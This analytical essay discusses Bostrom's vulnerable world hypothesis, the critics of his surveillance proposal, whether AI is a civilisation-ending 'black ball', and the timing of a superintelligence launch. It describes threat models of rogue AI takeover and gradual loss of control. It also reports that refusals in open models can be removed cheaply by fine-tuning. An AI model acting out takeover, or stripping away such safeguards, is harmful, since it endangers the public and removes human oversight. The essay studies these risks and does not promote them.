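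That leaves policing, which could stop a lone person with a pathogen, and global governance, which could stop governments from attacking each other. Some dangers require both, since a pathogen released in a country that refused to police its citizens could spread worldwide. Bostrom thinks the two together would stabilize most vulnerabilities. Manheim believes that global governance could also reduce the fragility of the systems he describes, but that preventive policing could not, because disaster in a fragile world doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

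### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the encrypted recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how such a system could be used.

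Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He doesn't predict that the cost will fall to $140, but he expects cheaper cameras and computing to make the system affordable soon. He thinks it might even save money by reducing ordinary crime.

Accuracy may be a harder problem than cost. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people. Even then, the system could wrongly single out no more than one person in 10,000, and it would have to catch nearly all the plotters.

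Waiting for a clear threat before building a surveillance system might not work. The system would take years to build, whereas a blogger could turn a published laboratory result into a recipe for mass destruction within days. Bostrom also doubts that governments would cooperate in time. The Cold War powers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. He therefore considers building the surveillance capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused.

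### Whether Bostrom recommends it

Many critics treat the Panopticon as Bostrom's proposal. Tabarrok, for instance, calls it a plan and argues that it would fail. Some of his readers objected that Bostrom only analyses it, and Bostrom does write that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments." Tabarrok granted that some of his wording was loose, but he pointed to the box headed "Policy Implications" at the front of the paper. Bostrom writes there that a general capacity to deal with inventions that democratize mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that in some scenarios the system would have to be in place before the invention arrives.

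The sentence in the box describes what a general defence would require, and someone can accept it and still think that such a defence would mean giving up too much. Tabarrok disputes the requirement, arguing that good vaccines could also stop a pathogen. His readers answered that a pathogen that vaccines would stop is not a black ball. This is true by definition, much like Tabarrok's claim that antidotes work, and it doesn't settle whether a pathogen that vaccines wouldn't stop is possible.

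Bostrom asserts that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether other considerations outweigh this reason. He also recommends more modest steps, including background checks in some biology laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

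Ćirković similarly reads Bostrom as supporting measures in proportion to the threat, and names Hobson and Corry (*Existential security*, 2023) among those who have misunderstood him. But the critics' complaint about emphasis is fair, because a reader could easily take Bostrom's paper as advice. He chose a policy journal, wrote that he would say "almost nothing" about the potential downsides because they were already well known, and closed by urging anyone with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental change may be the only general solution.

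### Whether a surveillance state would lower the risk

Bostrom briefly describes the downsides. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who know they are on record may stop saying anything provocative. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites some evidence for this last effect, a study by Murray and colleagues that found self-censorship in several societies, correlated with the introduction of AI surveillance. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even an unused system is dangerous because someone may later activate it, a danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

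Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the surveillance system, and showing each official only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it took the place of a worse one begun in a panic. Nielsen goes further and asks whether people could design surveillance that left them at least as free as they are now. He notes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet he sees surprisingly little harm from it. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems have had little outside oversight, since this leaves obvious improvements to try. Nobody has shown that such a design would stop a government determined to abuse it.

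Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would increase the risk of catastrophe, even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered. Many of the deadliest events in history were states killing or starving their own people. A world state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush dissent and hold back any technology that might create rivals. It would also have reason to want dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom mentions that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons to deter anyone from breaking away, and the Panopticon relies on AI connected to armed police. A government with the power to solve a problem also won't necessarily solve it. Tabarrok's example is farm subsidies, which most countries keep although economists have long considered them wasteful.

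Tabarrok overstates part of his case. He expects at least 15 per cent of the population to resent and resist a surveillance state, and warns that executing dissenters could be a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale, but governments rarely execute everyone who resents them. His central point, that surveillance could add more risk than it removes, does not depend on executions at that scale. Suppose black balls carry a 10 per cent risk of devastation over the next century and surveillance would remove all of it. Surveillance would still make the world more dangerous if the state running it had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing devastation itself. If the risk from black balls were only 1 in 2,000, even a very small chance of murderous tyranny would make surveillance the greater danger.

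One reader suggested that strong surveillance might be needed only for a limited period of high danger. Tabarrok replied that governments rarely hand back such powers. But the present arrangement may not last. *The Buckling World Hypothesis*, an essay from November 2023, compares society to a plastic ruler pressed from both ends, which stays straight until the force is great enough and then bends sharply to one side. It suggests that past some level of technology, states may likewise be pushed towards tyranny or anarchy, with no stable position in between. The essay offers no data for this, and acknowledges that societies can resist such pressure in ways a plastic ruler can't.

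Ćirković adds that surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to stop. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Creeping totalitarianism would radicalize more people, which would seem to justify more surveillance. A novel is weak evidence for this, and by Bostrom's reasoning about tenfold steps, the effect would be modest. Doubling the apocalyptic residual from 8,000 to 16,000 would raise the risk by only about 8 per cent. By the same reasoning, the deradicalization programmes Ćirković favours would have a limited benefit.

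Hanson also objects to Bostrom's method of arguing for policy from extreme scenarios. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that extreme cases are a poor guide to general rules, and he worries that policy built around very unlikely disasters will go wrong in the same way. Some extreme scenarios favour more government and others, such as a permanent world tyranny, favour less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He also thinks Bostrom was wrong to treat the downsides of governance as already well known, because anyone looking for new benefits of governance in the far future should look for new harms too.

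*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) discusses a similar difficulty, known as "Pascal's mugging", in which many tiny probabilities attached to enormous stakes overwhelm rational decision-making. Before acting on one such danger, people need credible bounds on its probability and stakes, and they need to look for other dangers that score as high or higher. Black balls are hard to assess this way because estimates of their probability depend heavily on starting assumptions. Bostrom's smaller proposals are easier to defend. Background checks in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, for example, would be useful against gray balls even if the urn contained no black ones.

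## Whether AI is a black ball

Bostrom does not classify AI in the 2019 paper, though he mentions it several times. He lists it with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones among technologies that might one day tempt states into a "safe first strike". In a note, he suggests that a race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field) could become a real Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have incentives to risk devastation. AI is also part of one of the defences he describes, the High-tech Panopticon, where it interprets the recordings.

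Another note considers rulers who kill much of their own population. This usually backfires today because it provokes revolts and wrecks the economy, but an AI police force could put down the revolts and robots could replace the workers. Bostrom thinks the same inventions would also weaken the motive for killing, since a secure ruler of a rich, automated economy could keep everyone comfortable at little cost.

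Bostrom was blunter in interviews. He told Business Insider in 2019 that AI was a bigger threat to human existence than climate change, and by 2025 he told The London Standard that "It's all happening now," according to *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025).

### What the claim requires

A technology could be a bigger threat than climate change and still be a gray ball. Someone who calls AI a black ball claims that some level of AI capability makes devastation extremely likely while policing and global governance stay as limited as they are now, and that protection will not arrive in time. The claim covers capabilities that AI does not yet have, so a harmless chatbot is weak evidence against it.

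Devastation could come by any route, so it can be likely even if no single route is close to certain. If there were four independent routes, each with a 40 per cent chance of leading to devastation, the chance that at least one would do so is 87 per cent. The routes are probably not independent, though. A government able to keep AI weapons away from terrorists might also be able to restrain its AI companies. If either all four routes led to devastation or none did, the combined chance would be only 40 per cent.

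"Extremely likely" is a demanding standard. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and said the industry was gambling with people's lives. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10 per cent. Gilman agrees with a critic who thinks the number had no basis. Even someone who accepts the estimate would need further reasons to call AI a black ball, although devastation at Bostrom's lower threshold must be at least as likely as extinction.

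Those reasons might come from repeated risk. If every new generation of AI carried an independent 10 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would reach 90 per cent after 22 generations. But if the early systems were safe for a reason that also applied to their successors, the risk would not keep accumulating.

### Four routes to devastation

A Type-0 accident would happen if well-coordinated developers judged a system safe and were wrong. Nielsen (2026) opened *Which Future?*, a talk on superintelligence, with the Castle Bravo miscalculation. AI developers can test a system before they release it, but some tests reveal little. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 95 per cent risk nearly always fails. But if its developers think the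 risk is equally likely to be 10 or 20 per cent, one pass makes them only 53 per cent confident of the lower figure, and five passes in a row make them 64 per cent confident.

AI could be a Type-1 black ball by giving many people access to weapons of mass destruction. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cultist asking a superintelligence to design a virus and help release it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that such people exist. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and police found that it had enough sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. The cult had the motive and the poison but lacked competence, which Nielsen fears AI will provide.

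Nielsen doubts that training AI systems to refuse such requests will work for long, because armies and open-source groups will set different limits and because refusals are cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that an open model could be fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars to be far more helpful for making pandemic agents. Refusals therefore protect the world only if nearly every sufficiently capable system refuses, because the cultist needs just one that will help. The cultist would still need materials and a laboratory.

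On the Type-2a route, competition makes people run risks they would all prefer to avoid. Bostrom describes a leading developer who must either launch a superintelligence before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. Gilman reports that Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, said the people who know the technology best are the most alarmed, and that competition keeps them working on it anyway. This is one employee's account, but it closely matches the incentive in Bostrom's note. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that any lead the front-runner has is a matter of months, which leaves little time for caution.

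On the Type-2b route, people lose control of AI gradually, without anyone having to launch anything dangerous. Companies give trading systems, personal assistants and artificial companions a little more independence because these systems work better that way. Nielsen points to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms contributed to markets losing more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. He doubts that people could simply switch off systems that society had come to depend on.

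The temptation to use AI is certainly large enough. An assistant that saves one hour in a 40-hour week is worth 2.5 per cent of income, well above the 1 per cent that Bostrom thought might tempt half of humanity. The harm is much less certain, because markets recovered quickly from the flash crash and nobody has shown that many small transfers of control would add up to devastation.

### Black, gray or white

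Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most pessimistic answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think superintelligence would almost certainly cause human extinction, and they want nations to ban advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. If they are right, superintelligence is a black ball. Enforcing their ban would take much stronger global governance than the world has now, which is one of the protections against black balls that Bostrom discusses.

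Nielsen shares much of their alarm, but for a different reason. He calls a takeover by rogue AI the most discussed instance of the vulnerable world hypothesis, but thinks the emphasis on it is a mistake. In his view, the underlying danger is the power that superintelligence gives to whoever has it, whether people or machines. Because of the emphasis on rogue AI, readers who find such a takeover implausible tend to dismiss the whole risk, including the danger from people using superintelligence.

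The case for calling AI a gray ball is that people have usually allowed an invention and then dealt with its problems as they appeared. Nielsen concedes that for every failure like asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of inventions that existing institutions largely brought under control. He expects this approach to work well for AI in the short term, with superintelligence helping the defenders, but he worries that a sudden jump in capability might leave institutions no time to adapt.

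Some people think AI could be the best white ball. Bostrom writes that an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably does what people intend, could counter new bioweapons and help governments coordinate to avoid war. A commenter on the EA Forum's page for *ASI existential risk* objects that Nielsen's preferred defences only delay the danger, whereas an aligned superintelligence would be a stable long-term solution.

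Tabarrok, the critic who wants to draw from the urn faster, thinks this kind of answer is close to a tautology. If "aligned" means doing what is good for humanity, then an aligned system is white by definition, and the open question is whether anyone can build one before someone builds an unaligned one. Nielsen thinks even building an aligned system would not be enough. Unless one organization became totally dominant, other groups would build superintelligences aligned with their own aims, and some of those aims would conflict.

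The commenter and Nielsen may both be right. One aligned superintelligence with power over all its rivals could probably stabilize the world, but that world would no longer be in Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom allowed for something similar in 2019, when he wrote that a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would, in theory, satisfy the need for global governance. AI would then be a white ball only because someone had used it to build a kind of world government, which brings dangers of tyranny.

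### Several balls, or another hand in the urn

AI is more than one ball. A program that designs proteins, a system that tracks submarines and a superintelligence with its own goals are different inventions and could easily have different colours. Bostrom's notes treat them separately, which seems right.

The elastic bands between balls in Bostrom's urn matter here because drawing one kind of AI may pull out another. Nielsen's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s as a way of aligning AI. It looked like a white ball, but it made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and that success helped start a race towards superintelligence, a much darker ball. Nielsen concludes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction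 or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

AI can also be used to draw new balls from the urn. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) argued that superintelligence would be unlike any other invention because it would bring explosive progress in every scientific and technological field. Nielsen calls it a "supercharger" that might quickly uncover dangers people would otherwise have found centuries later or never.

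Mirror bacteria are a good test of this idea. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, and some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognize them. Many of the researchers working on mirror life recently published a warning in *Science* and stopped their work. In terms of Bostrom's urn, they recognized a ball as dangerous before drawing it and left it in. Their restraint works because few other people have the skills to continue, but a capable AI could give those skills to people who had never read the warning.

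If AI mainly speeds up the drawing of balls from the urn, the danger depends heavily on what else is in the urn. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen called this a crux of many arguments about AI risk. People who believe the world is friendly expect faster discovery to bring mostly benefits, while those who believe it is vulnerable expect it to turn up something ruinous. Nielsen had expected everyone to hold one of these two views, but he found a third group who did not want to discuss the question.

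He also thinks professional background shapes these intuitions. Physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce shocking results, such as a nuclear chain reaction, while economists have had less reason to expect them. This explains only some of the disagreement, because someone could believe that every other ball in the urn was harmless and still fear that a superintelligence would take control.

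### Evidence from 2026

The most direct evidence on access to weapons is a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not made such work easy for beginners, but much weaker evidence about later models or about trained scientists like those in Aum Shinrikyo.

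A trial of 153 people would also almost certainly miss a small effect, such as AI raising each person's chance of success by one percentage point. But if 8,000 people, Bostrom's rough figure for the apocalyptic residual, all made the attempt, that increase would mean 80 more successes. Any one of them could be catastrophic if the pathogen could kill billions from a single release.

In software security, AI helps attackers and defenders at once. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's count of newly recorded software flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before.

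The number of exploited software flaws has roughly doubled without anything close to devastation. This looks like many gray balls coming out quickly. Software may be a poor guide to biology, though, because a company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, far faster than anyone can update human immune systems.

The clearest evidence that AI speeds up discovery comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Past rates of discovery are therefore a bad guide to future ones, at least in fields that depend mostly on thought. A proof requires no uranium or laboratory animals and can be checked by a computer, whereas weapons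 and vaccines have to work in the physical world, which slows their development. The count supports the view that AI will draw balls from the urn faster, but it doesn't show what colour they will be.

### The cost of leaving balls in the urn

Slowing technological progress also has a downside. In a note to the 2019 paper, Bostrom introduced the "bleeding world hypothesis", on which the world loses a great deal of value while progress is delayed. People who might have lived far longer and better with mature technology grow old and die, and suffering it could prevent continues. Natural disasters may also have a steady chance of ending civilization before it finishes developing. He adds stranger possibilities, including unknown physics that would let people create baby universes full of happy inhabitants. In a bleeding world, the devastation that nature causes by default may outweigh the danger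 from technology.

Bostrom's 2026 paper develops the part of this argument that concerns people alive today. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to playing Russian roulette.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure; if success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

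Waiting to launch may be better, because safety research can reduce the risk, but people continue to die in the meantime. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. By Bostrom's equations, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*). If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk is about 19 per cent. The wait would be a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, and about eight months if it starts at 20 per cent.

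This result is startling given that in 2019 Bostrom treated the death of 15 per cent of humanity as grave enough to justify drastic countermeasures. The two papers do not contradict each other, because the later one weighs the danger against more than a thousand extra years of life for each survivor and gives no weight to people not yet born.

In more detailed versions of the model, a preference for benefits that come soon usually lengthens the wait before launch if life afterward would be longer but no better, and can shorten it if life would be much better. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the capability exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system. The original urn model doesn't allow for such a pause, because drawing a black ball is already the disaster.

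Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Governments might exempt military projects, and enforcing a worldwide ban could make totalitarianism more likely.

Steven Levy wrote in the introduction to his May 2026 WIRED interview with Bostrom, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, that "a small chance" of annihilation might be worth the risk. The risk that can be worth taking under the models is much higher. Bostrom described himself to Levy as a "fretful optimist", according to Futurism's *Matrix Math*. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

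In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. In what appears to be his reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he declines to say that focusing on existing people is the correct view or the one he would endorse all things considered. Counting future generations could reverse the result, because they would lose everything to extinction but perhaps very little to a delay of a few decades.

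Existing people also differ in when they should want a launch. By Bostrom's reasoning, someone old or seriously ill should generally want it earlier than someone young and healthy, so it matters who decides. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Safety research can then increase the danger to everyone else. If a developer will launch at any risk below 20 per cent, research that cuts the risk from 25 per cent to 15 leads it to launch when it would otherwise have waited, and everyone else faces a 15 per cent chance of death.
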